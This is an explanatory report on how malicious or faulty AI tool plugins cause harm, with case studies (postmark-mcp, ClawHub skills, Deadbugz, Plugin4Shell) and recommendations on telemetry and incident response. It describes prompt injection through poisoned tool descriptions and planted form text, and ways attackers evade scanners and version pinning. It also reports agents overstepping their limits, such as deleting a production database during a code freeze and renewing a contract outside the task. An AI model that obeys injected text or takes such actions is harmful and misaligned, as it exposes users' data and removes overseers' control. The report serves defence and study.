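# Detecting and responding to harm caused through AI tool plugins

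## What is a tool plugin, and how can it cause harm?

A tool plugin is a third-party extension that lets an AI system do more than write text, such as search a database, send an email, run a program or pay a bill. The system is usually an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result before choosing the next one. An agent often has its user's access to files and accounts, so a malicious or faulty plugin can leak data, destroy it or spend money before anyone checks.

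Most plugins are now either MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between agents and such servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task.

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A developer put a web service online with a file describing it, and the model used the description to decide when to call the service. These plugins ran only inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI retired them in the spring of 2024. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. One MCP server can serve many applications, including Claude and ChatGPT. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that MCP is needed because a model without tools can only list steps for a person to carry out by hand. Anthropic added skills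 in October 2025. The latest revision of MCP dates from July 2026.

### The path of a tool call

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a flight from London to New York next week. Before the user types anything, someone has found a flight-booking server in a registry (a public catalogue of plugins) and added it to the settings of the host application, which runs the agent and connects it to plugins. The host requests a list of tools from each server and merges their names, parameters and descriptions into a single list (*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025). The booking server in the example offers four tools: FlightSearch, SeatSelection, Reservation and PaymentProcessor.

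When the request arrives, the host sends the model a single block of text containing the host's standing instructions, the tool list, the conversation so far and the new request. The model sees only the tool descriptions, not the plugin's code, and picks FlightSearch because its description fits the request. It then writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments such as the two cities and the date. The model does not execute the call itself. The host turns it into a message in the protocol's format and sends it to the server.

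That message can be very short. A sample on the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog contains little more than a method (a tool call), a tool name ("search"), one argument ("otters") and the name and version of the application that sent it. It doesn't include the user's original request or the model's reason for making the call.

The plugin's code then runs, either on the user's computer or on a remote machine. It queries the airline's database and returns a list of flights to the host, which adds the list to the bundle and runs the model again. The model may answer the user or write another call, to Reservation or PaymentProcessor. The plugin's response therefore reaches the model as text, like the user's request, and models cannot reliably tell information from instructions in that text.

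A model can call a tool without a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any call. People also tire of approving calls. The security company Ox Security tested the effect of a standing approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the Haiku 3.5 model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, a malicious server requested a harmless file, the user chose "always allow", and the server then obtained, without another prompt, a type of file that holds passwords. Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented.

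### Who runs and sees what

Five parties are involved in the path, though one company may fill several of these roles. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI develops the model and also makes the host.

| Party | What it runs | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, usually on its own servers | The text that hosts send to the model and the text the model writes, across many customers; not what a plugin's code does |
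| Maker of the host application | The program that holds the conversation and sends the calls | The conversation and the calls to every plugin, if the host runs on the maker's servers; otherwise only what the program reports back |
| Plugin publisher | The plugin's code, if the plugin is remote | Calls to its own plugin, from all its users |
| Registry | The catalogue, and often the downloads | Publishers' accounts, the versions on offer and download counts; no tool calls |
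| Deploying organisation | Staff accounts, permissions, devices and internal systems | Its own logs, devices and network; little of what passes between outside cloud services |

A plugin's publisher sees little of the conversation by design. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the context it needs, so that one plugin cannot read what another returns. As a result, an honest publisher who receives a call to delete a record cannot know whether the user asked for it. The rule also covers only the protocol's own messages, so a malicious server on the user's computer can still read the files there directly.

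How much the deploying organisation sees depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) contrasts agents on the customer's own infrastructure, where the customer controls the credentials and the running program, with agents on a provider's platform, where the customer mainly decides who may use the agent and what it may reach. Platform agents are hard to monitor from outside. Nudge Security, which sells monitoring of such tools, found that its median customer with any agents had seven, and that many of these used the login of the employee who built them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that the logs then show the employee and not the agent. Data that moves directly between cloud services also bypasses the company network, where the inspection tools sit.

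Registries check less than their users may assume. MCP servers and skills are distributed through the same registries as ordinary software, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that they inherit the existing problems with hijacked accounts and malicious uploads. MCP also has an official registry. Errico and colleagues note that a publisher need only prove control of a code repository or a web domain to list a server there. The registry does not review the code or scan it for malware before listing it.

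### Five causes of harm

A plugin may be malicious from its first version. For example, an attacker might publish a Slack connector that works as promised but also copies every message to a stranger. It is easy to make such a plugin look official. When Errico and colleagues wrote their paper, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI carried two unofficial packages named slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. Errico and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious, but they point out that the install command looks official and doesn't show the user who is behind the package.

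An update can also make a clean plugin harmful after people have come to trust it. This happened with postmark-mcp, an unofficial email server that began sending its author copies of users' messages. The harmful code can also come from someone other than the author. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's official Agent Framework package (a toolkit for building agents, not a plugin) with code that stole cloud credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the package had 192,534 monthly downloads, and the framework kept working normally while the stealer ran each time Python started.

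Some plugins are more exposed to this than others. Many users configure MCP servers to fetch the newest version every time the agent loads. Noma Security, another security vendor, argues that skills resist such attacks because they are usually static files that users update by hand, as Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports. But TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added credential-stealing code later, with one family of skills reaching 1.7 million downloads. The publisher of a remote server can change its code at any time, without the customer updating anything. Someone else can also take over the server's address. Ox examined 5,095 hostnames in a survey of 15,465 MCP servers, and over 2% no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so a buyer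 could have posed as the vanished server.

A plugin with harmless code can still carry an attack in its tool description, the text that the model reads to choose a tool. For example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers might also tell the model to read the user's private key and pass it as a third argument. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Because the host shows the model the whole tool list, a poisoned description can affect how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that the agent cannot distinguish a server with a poisoned tool description from a legitimate one.

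Injected text also arrives through tools that aren't malicious. In ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma disclosed in 2025, an outsider types instructions into a company's public sales-enquiry form. An employee later asks Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, to process the enquiry. The agent follows the planted instructions, looks up sensitive records and sends them out inside the address of an image. Replacing the tool that fetched the enquiry would not prevent the attack, because that tool worked correctly.

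Leaks of this kind require text from strangers, access to private data and a way to send data out. Errico and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta", an existing term. Noma found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also had the other two in the same set of tools. The three can also come from separate plugins that don't look dangerous on their own, as when a product manager connects an agent to a help desk, a data warehouse and an email account.

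Finally, a model can misuse a legitimate tool with no attacker involved. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, a period when changes were forbidden. OpenAI describes a subtler, hypothetical case in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to avoid interrupting the invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but entering into a contract was never part of its task. Every call in such a case is well formed and every permission is valid. Chu notes more generally that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action is harmful.

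Real incidents mix these causes. An attacker got a malicious change into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, through a public contribution to its source code. The change contained written instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, so the attack combined a poisoned update with prompt injection. Some harm also falls outside the five causes. A bug in Asana's MCP server exposed customers' data to other customers. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to pull data from hundreds of Salesforce accounts.

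### How common harmful plugins are

Published attacks are a poor guide to the harms users encounter. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and found that attacks on tools, MCP and the action layer made up the largest share. The count covers only attacks that people have described, many of them in laboratories, and deliberately excludes ordinary model errors.

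For its *Plug and Pray* report, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills, so the total includes ordinary software packages as well as plugins. The report's percentages describe smaller groups and are easy to misread.

Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, and code that runs on installation or import appeared in 16%. The magazine doesn't report how many servers Ox flagged, so readers can't work out the rates among all MCP servers from its article. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, which fits the fact that skills are mostly text and are attacked through that text.

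Ox also found that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controls, where a customer cannot verify which code is running. This figure seems to refer to MCP servers, but the article doesn't say whether it covers all of them or only the flagged ones. Publisher hosting is not evidence of malice, since much legitimate software runs this way.

The remaining figure is that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. This presumably means 82% of the components Ox judged malicious, because the number makes little sense otherwise, but the article does not confirm this or specify which of the four ecosystems the figure covers. The first version Ox observed may also not be the first one published, so the 82% could include plugins that became malicious in an earlier update. The figure still suggests that a check which only compares each new version with the last would miss most malicious components.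 Malicious updates could still cause as much harm or more, because the 82% counts components rather than victims, and one hijacked plugin with a million users can do more damage than hundreds that nobody installs.

OX Security has a commercial interest in this subject, having advertised a platform that tracks every active agent and MCP connection in a July 2026 press release (OX Security, 2026). Its figures are useful for showing which forms malicious plugins take, but they are much weaker evidence of how many there are.

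### Telemetry, traces and incident response

Investigators need records to find out which cause led to a particular harm. The records that a running system produces about its own activity are called telemetry. In the flight example, the host can log when the model called PaymentProcessor and for what amount, the server can log the request it received, and the user's computer can log the network connection. A trace links the records of one task through a shared identifier, so that an investigator can follow the booking from the user's request to the payment. This identifier is more important since the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed the protocol's own sessions, so each request is now sent on its own. Tool calls are easier to record this way than skills, because a skill takes effect inside the model.

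Incident response is the organised work that begins when someone notices signs of harm. If the flight plugin turned out to be stealing card numbers, the organisation would disconnect it, cancel the credentials it held, use the trace to find which bookings it had handled, repair what damage it could and tell the affected travellers. Much of the advice on how to do this has had little testing. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it, and found that researchers had directly assessed only 278.

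## How have harmful plugins been found, and why did earlier checks miss them?

Security companies found nearly all of the publicly known harmful plugins, usually by scanning a registry or comparing a new version of a plugin with the previous one. None of the best-known cases began with a victim noticing something odd in its own records. Earlier checks missed these plugins mainly because some did nothing that looks like malware and others changed after review.

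Koi, Zenity Labs, AIR and Pillar Security made the main discoveries. All four sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, so it matters whether a registry or platform has confirmed their reports.

| Case | What it was | Made public | Found by | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | An email server with a malicious update | 25 September 2025 | Koi | 1,643 downloads of all versions |
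| ClawHub skills | Malicious skills in one registry | February 2026 | Koi | 341 of 2,857 skills |
| AIR's test skill | An experiment with a harmless payload | June 2026 | AIR, which built it | About 26,000 agents |
| Deadbugz | An attempt to spread a malicious server | 12 August 2026 | Pillar Security | 23 proposed changes to other projects, none merged |
| skills.sh clones | Copied skills with credential-stealing code added later | August 2026 | Zenity Labs | 1.7 million installs |
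| Plugin4Shell | A flaw in how agents install plugins | 17 September 2026 | AIR | Four coding agents |

### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. It had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025, someone else copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. The copy worked as advertised until version 1.0.16, which added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to the uploader's address.

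Accounts disagree on how long the tool was legitimate before it turned malicious, but its publication dates rule out a period of months. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The Hacker News also gives 17 September for version 1.0.16. Koi, which discovered the backdoor, wrote that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and BeyondMachines reported that this one had been.

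A separate record, ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, fits these dates. It lists version 1.0.9 as 14 days old and the malware report on it as three days old. If that version appeared on 15 September, the report came eleven days later, on 26 September, the day after Koi's public disclosure.

The clean versions therefore lasted about two days. The harmful code was on npm for at most eight days, because Snyk found the package gone on 25 September. Two days is too short to build much of a track record, which weakens the popular account, repeated by Postmark, that the attacker built trust over fifteen versions. Users more likely trusted the familiar name, the working code and the developer's genuine-looking GitHub profile. A company that waited ten days before installing any new release would not have run the harmful version.

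It is less clear when Koi noticed. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that Koi "flagged an update on September 17", which could be the date of the update or of the flag. Koi doesn't say when it detected the update, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's public report to 25 September, so the delay between detection and warning could be anything from a few hours to eight days.

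Koi's automated system flagged version 1.0.16 because its behaviour had changed from earlier versions, and a researcher who read the code found the extra email recipient on line 231. Ordinary malware checks had little to detect because, as Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains, the package contained no disguised code and didn't steal stored passwords. It sent email, which is what users had installed it to do, and the npm account belonged to an active developer with 31 other packages. ReversingLabs listed some weak warning signs, such as a recent publication date and no declared source repository, but many harmless packages share them.

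#### How many emails leaked

The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's much-quoted estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day comes from a short calculation:

- 1,500 weekly downloads × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the download figure is a measurement. Koi openly guessed the other two numbers and assumed that every active download belonged to a different organisation. The package was on npm for about ten days, so the 1,500 "weekly" downloads are nearly all the downloads it ever had. They include clean versions, repeat installs by the same developer, and automatic downloads by mirrors and security scanners. If 2% of the downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the same calculation gives 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

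Infosecurity Magazine also reported the estimate inconsistently. It wrote that 20% of 15,000 users were active, which would make 3,000 organisations, but kept Koi's figure of 300.

Snyk printed the code of version 1.0.18, which has one tool for ordinary emails and another for emails built from a template. Only the first contains the hidden recipient, so "every email" is also an overstatement. Semgrep notes that Postmark uses templates by default, so a good part of what users sent through the plugin may not have been copied to that recipient. Emails that a company's other software sent through Postmark without the plugin, probably including many password resets, were never exposed.

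#### What removal achieved

Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installs, but packages already installed on users' machines kept sending blind copies of emails until someone uninstalled them.

Two parties outside the security trade back up the main facts. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that version 1.0.16 contained the backdoor. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, credits the same finding to Google's open-source security team. Neither gives a number of victims or stolen emails, so the only figures for those are Koi's guesses.

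### Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh

ClawHub is the registry for skills used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026 Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 there, or 12%. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the main campaign, ClawHavoc. Its skills contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Unlike the postmark-mcp backdoor, such an instruction is suspicious in itself, and anyone who reads the skill closely can find it.

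Trent also reports a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, roughly one seventy-fifth of Koi's rate. The two counts cover different sets of skills, and confirming malice case by case is a stricter test than flagging it. In the larger analysis, a single attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. A mass upload like this can also raise a small registry's rate within days but barely change a large collection's.

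Both figures count listings, so neither shows how many users installed a malicious skill.

The clones on skills.sh, another registry, raise the opposite problem, because the figure reported for them counts installs, and the number of victims is almost certainly much smaller. Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 that one family, which turned malicious only after a later change, had reached 1.7 million installs.

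The first reason is timing. Anyone who installed a clone before the attackers added the harmful code received a clean copy. Users usually update skills by hand, so many of those copies may have stayed clean. However, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

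One user can also account for many installs. A person who installs five skills from the same family adds five to the total, and automated systems may install the same skill each time they set up a fresh machine. Installs of MCP servers can also add up quickly. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that a coding assistant on a workstation at the network-monitoring company Corelight started one server 162 times in a week, and that the machine's cache held 19 separate builds of the same release.

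Attackers also have a reason to inflate the counter, since a popular skill looks safe. An installed skill does nothing until an agent loads it, and even then the model may refuse the instruction or the host application may block the action.

Estimating the number of victims would require a count of the separate machines where the harmful version ran and reached a password or key. An install counter doesn't measure this, and it can miss victims when, for example, one developer installs a skill and shares it with a whole team through a common code repository. The harm could still be serious, because even if only 1% of the installs led to a theft, there would be 17,000 thefts.

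### The gap between review and use

A check before installation protects the user only if the plugin that runs later is the same one that was checked. That condition failed at a different point in each of three cases from the summer of 2026: an experiment, an attempted attack and a software flaw.

For its experiment, AIR built a skill that claimed to make web pages with one of Google's design tools. The maintainers of a popular skill marketplace accepted it after a few days. The skill was then listed with the marketplace's own total of about 36,000 GitHub stars, although hardly anyone had used it. AIR also ran it through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that all of them rated it safe.

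The rating was correct for the files the scanners saw, but the skill also relied on material outside those files, which AIR controlled. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed that material. The changed version made each agent send its user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some on corporate accounts.

Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR published it while launching its own marketplace. AIR later said it had "seized control" of the agents, which goes well beyond collecting an email address. There is stronger evidence that the method works. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a skill that fetches outside content can change after someone has vetted it.

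*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text. It behaved normally at first, but after some ordinary use it began sending the agent different tool descriptions, containing instructions to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. The malicious text had been in the server's code from the start, but a brief test would have shown only harmless descriptions.

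A single GitHub account tried to spread the server on 10 August 2026 by sending 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Most of them would have added the server to a project's settings. By the time Pillar Security, Fogel's employer, published its warning on 12 August, 19 of the requests were closed, four were open and none had been merged. Fogel reports no victims.

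The people who decide what enters a project seem to have stopped this attack, though they accepted AIR's skill. They may not have recognised the danger, since a maintainer might close an unwanted request from a stranger without studying it. Readers also have to trust the discoverer less for Deadbugz than in most cases, because the requests and the server's source code were public, and Pillar triggered the changed descriptions by sending the live server harmless text.

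The usual defence against later changes is pinning. A reviewer approves one exact version of a plugin, the marketplace records that version's fingerprint, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that broke this defence in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the approved version but did not check that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the place where a plugin's code was stored could supply different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. Where plugins updated automatically, this could happen without any action by the user.

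AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the four companies in June and published on 17 September. It built working demonstrations against all four agents but reported no real attack. The companies' responses confirm that the problem was real. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, Google retired Gemini CLI without a fix, and Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when AIR published. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own hosting service blocks the trick, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

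AIR's wider claim, that attackers could easily gain the control they need, is harder to judge. AIR bases it on 925 skills already in use that "were hijacked" from their maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. It doesn't make clear whether criminals took over those skills in a large unreported attack or AIR did so in a large experiment to show that it was possible. The figure shouldn't count as evidence of harm until AIR or a registry clarifies which happened.

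Pinning can also fail with no attacker and no flaw in the agent. On the Corelight workstation, the settings pinned an MCP server to one exact release and nobody changed them, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The pin covered only the server's own code, and the launcher fetched the supporting packages afresh from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the environment. Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could pull in new code in a similar way.

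None of that new code was malicious. But the servers on this workstation could access the company's firewall and security monitoring, and a hijacked package would have gained the same access. In June 2026, a self-spreading program did infect MCP-themed packages on PyPI.

One remedy is to freeze a plugin together with its supporting packages. Corelight did this with five servers and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. However, frozen code doesn't receive security fixes, and one of the servers already had 40 packages older than the current ones on the day Corelight froze it. A company that freezes its plugins has to check them for known flaws and update them itself.

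### What scanning before installation does catch

Scanning works best on plugins that don't hide their harmful content. Koi's count on ClawHub shows that a registry can hold hundreds of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports a second audit, of nearly 4,000 ClawHub skills, in which more than a third had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Trent attributes that audit to Snyk and lists malware, prompt injection and exposed passwords among the critical issues. Ox Security found that 82% of malicious components were already malicious when first observed, so in those cases a scan at installation at least has something to find.

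A skill can have a critical issue without being malicious, though. Its author may have carelessly left a password in it, for example. If the 13.4% rate of critical issues in Snyk's audit and the 0.16% rate of confirmed malicious skills in the larger analysis applied to the same registry, only about one in 85 skills with a critical issue would be confirmed as malicious. This ratio is only a rough illustration because the two studies covered different skills and used different definitions, but it suggests why users who often see such warnings may stop reading them.

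A scanner can also miss a harmful plugin if it doesn't check for the kind of attack the plugin uses. After the postmark-mcp discovery, Snyk advised users to run its MCP-Scan tool, which searches for poisoned tool descriptions and risky combinations of tools. Snyk acknowledged in the same passage that this attack used ordinary code, not manipulated text. The server's tool descriptions were harmless, so a scanner that examined only descriptions would not have flagged the attack.

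Different scanners often give conflicting results for the same skill, as The Hacker News notes, partly because each examines the package without the outside material it depends on. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker can also keep changing a package and testing it until it passes. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that a package is safe when the attacker is determined rather than careless.

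No source reports what share of real malicious plugins scanners flag (their recall). Calculating it would require knowing how many malicious plugins the scanners missed. The known cases can't provide that number, because most of them were found by a scanner or researcher.

Repeating the scan helps with some of the missed cases. Koi caught postmark-mcp because its system examined the new version instead of relying on an earlier clean result. The same approach might have caught the skills.sh clones when their code changed. It would not have caught AIR's skill, whose own files never changed, unless the scanner also followed the link to the outside material. Detecting changes that happen while a plugin is running, as with Deadbugz, requires tools that monitor the agent as it works.

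Registries run their own checks, which can be fast. During a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a Python package with credential-stealing code on PyPI, believing it was in a simulation. Trent reports that PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's scanner, whose credentials the package stole. The package was not a plugin, but some plugins are also distributed through PyPI.

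After several attacks in September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter logins and tighter rules for the tokens used to publish packages. These changes make it harder to hijack an honest developer's account, but they would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose developer published the malicious version from his own account. Users would have avoided it by following Semgrep's simplest advice, which was to use the server that Postmark itself offered on GitHub.

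### Whether victims noticed first

In the reported cases, outsiders gave the first warning. The Hacker News mentions no organisation that noticed AIR's skill before AIR described it, even though the skill had sent out email addresses from corporate accounts. Corelight came closest to finding a problem through an organisation's own records, when it spotted the changing packages on a workstation in its lab. But Corelight sells monitoring, and it found a weakness rather than an attack.

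Trent also describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a software company employee's session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package. The infection spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. The attack had a real victim, but Trent doesn't mention what first alerted the company, and the harmful part was again an ordinary package.

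No victim is known to have given the first public warning about any of these plugins, but victims may notice them more often than the public cases suggest. A company that finds a malicious plugin in its own logs has little reason to publish it and some reason to keep it quiet, whereas a company that sells scanners can attract customers by publishing what it finds. We therefore can't tell from the public cases how often internal monitoring works.

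The postmark-mcp code suggests why users might miss such an attack. In the version Snyk printed, the plugin's log recorded each email's intended recipient and subject but not the hidden copy. The agent received a message that the email had been sent to the intended address. A user who checked the conversation or the log would have found nothing wrong.

The email service's records were a better place to look. Koi and Snyk both told users to search their email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, and Postmark told them to check the logs for suspicious activity. Signs of the theft were probably in the logs from the first copied email, but no user is known to have found them before Koi's report.

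## What must be recorded to detect and reconstruct harm?

To notice harm and work out how it happened, an organisation needs a current list of its agents and plugins, and a record of each tool call that includes the text sent and returned. The main open standard for such records leaves that text out by default. Official audit logs also have gaps, and two of Microsoft's missed agent activity until outsiders pointed out the gaps.

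### Listing agents and plugins

When a researcher announces that a plugin is malicious, an organisation must first find out whether it has that plugin and where. A useful inventory lists the machine, the user, the agent that loads the plugin, the account the agent acts under and the installed version. The version number alone can be misleading, since Corelight's pinned server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. The inventory should therefore also include a hash of the installed files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

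Many plugins are never added to such a list. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a vendor's measurements from nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from the central inventory, though Canale and Soulis don't say how many.

MCP servers are easiest to find through configuration files. Claude Desktop, Codex and Cursor each list their servers in a file in the user's profile, so a program can find them even when the agent isn't running. Many agents also read configuration files stored inside individual projects, which a scan of the profile misses.

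Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that combines six kinds of evidence: configuration files, program names and signatures, running processes, network connections, installation records and traces of past use. On their test machine, Claude Code left all six kinds. A short home-made Python script that imitated an agent left only two, a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command-line program it had started.

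Looking for programs that connect to the internet and run commands is not enough to identify AI agents, because much ordinary software does both. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in the service they contact, such as an AI model for one and a package catalogue for the other. A detector that uses only behaviour must flag both twins or neither. Agent Detector therefore checks first whether a program contacts a known AI service, and then whether it runs commands.

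Canale and Soulis tested this on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeated five times on one workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, and the same people built the detector and the agents, so the results show that the idea can work but not how well it would work across a company.

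Agent Detector scans once an hour and detected an agent that ran intermittently in about one scan out of three. If the scans were independent, eight in a row would all miss such an agent about 4% of the time, because (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04. The detector will usually miss an agent that runs once for a few seconds. It also misses agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment in Windows. Continuous logging of processes and connections could catch short-lived agents, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

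### A sample record of one tool call

Suppose the flight-booking agent from the earlier example pays for a ticket. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | What happened just before and after the call? |
| User | j.ortiz | Whose task was this, and who may need a warning? |
| Agent | travel-assistant, using its own account | Did the agent or the person act, and with what access? |
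| Trace identifier | 4bf92f35, step 6 | Which request and earlier responses led to the call? |
| Model | The name requested and the exact version that answered | Did the behaviour begin with a new model version? |
| Plugin | booking-server 2.3.1, file fingerprint 9c1e07 | Did the harmful version run here? |
| Tool-list fingerprint | 71ab4d | Had anyone changed the descriptions that the model read? |
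| Arguments | PaymentProcessor, £412, the airline's account | What did the agent send or change, and did the user ask for it? |
| Response | "Payment accepted", with a booking reference | What text did the plugin return to the model? |
| Decision | Allowed by the rule "travel under £500" | Which person or rule permitted the call? |

The tool-list fingerprint would have changed when the Deadbugz server swapped its tool descriptions, even if the server's name and version had stayed the same. The fingerprint should cover every description the model received, including those of tools the agent never called. The organisation also needs to store one copy of each distinct list, because a fingerprint shows only that the text changed.

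The July 2026 revision of MCP makes changes to a server's tool list easier to detect. According to Model Context Protocol, servers now return their tools in a fixed order, so a reordered list is no longer mistaken for a changed one. Applications may also reuse a stored copy of the list for a while, so the copy given to the model may differ from what the server currently offers. The host application should therefore fingerprint the copy it gave the model.

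The decision field should show whether an approval came from a fresh click, a standing permission or an automatic rule. For a click, the record should also keep the text that the user saw. In Ox Security's test of "always allow" in Claude Code, a log that marked both file requests only as "approved" would make it look as if the user had agreed to the second one.

Even a complete record of this kind shows only what the plugin received and returned, so it would not have included the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent.

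### What existing standards record

The broadest published list comes from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written under the standards body OASIS. It recommends ten types of telemetry:

- model activity
- prompt injection
- risky content
- drift in a model's inputs or outputs
- agent workflows
- MCP messages
- document-retrieval workflows
- suspected incidents
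- tool calls
- changes to the AI system, such as updates and shutdowns

The framework also names twelve attributes to record, including the time, the identity of the user or machine, the prompt, the model's output, the model version, the tool calls and a trace or session identifier. These cover much of the sample record, but the list has no separate field for a plugin's version, a fingerprint of the tool descriptions or an approval decision. The Coalition for Secure AI presents the twelve as a selection, so an organisation can add the missing fields. One that copies the list unchanged would struggle to investigate a poisoned tool description.

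OpenTelemetry is an open standard that specifies names and formats for telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and a trace is made up of linked spans. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that looks up an order. The trace has a span for the whole task, which contains separate spans for the model's decision to call a tool, the call as the host sent it, the same call as the MCP server received it, and the model's final answer.

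By default, these spans contain metadata, such as the tool's name and the time of the call, but not the text of prompts, arguments or responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that software should not capture prompts and model outputs by default but should let users opt in. Tool arguments and results are also optional. The conventions recommend recording the description of the tool that the agent called. They advise against recording the full list of tools by default because it can be large. Recording a fingerprint of the list instead would avoid that problem.

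These conventions are still changing. In May 2026 their status was "Development", with no public date for a stable version, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now directs readers to a separate repository. Older software may keep using earlier field names, so two agents in one company can record the same fact under different names. A search for only one name will miss records that use the other.

Software that supports OpenTelemetry may also record nothing until a user configures it. Developers added tracing to the official MCP toolkit for Python in March 2026. According to *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026), the code records spans only after a user sets up a system to collect them.

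MCP now relies on such outside systems. Its July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, or of plain error output for servers on the user's computer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also standardises the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from the host to the server and onward to other services. Previously, according to the same account, developers could have broken the link between records by choosing different names.

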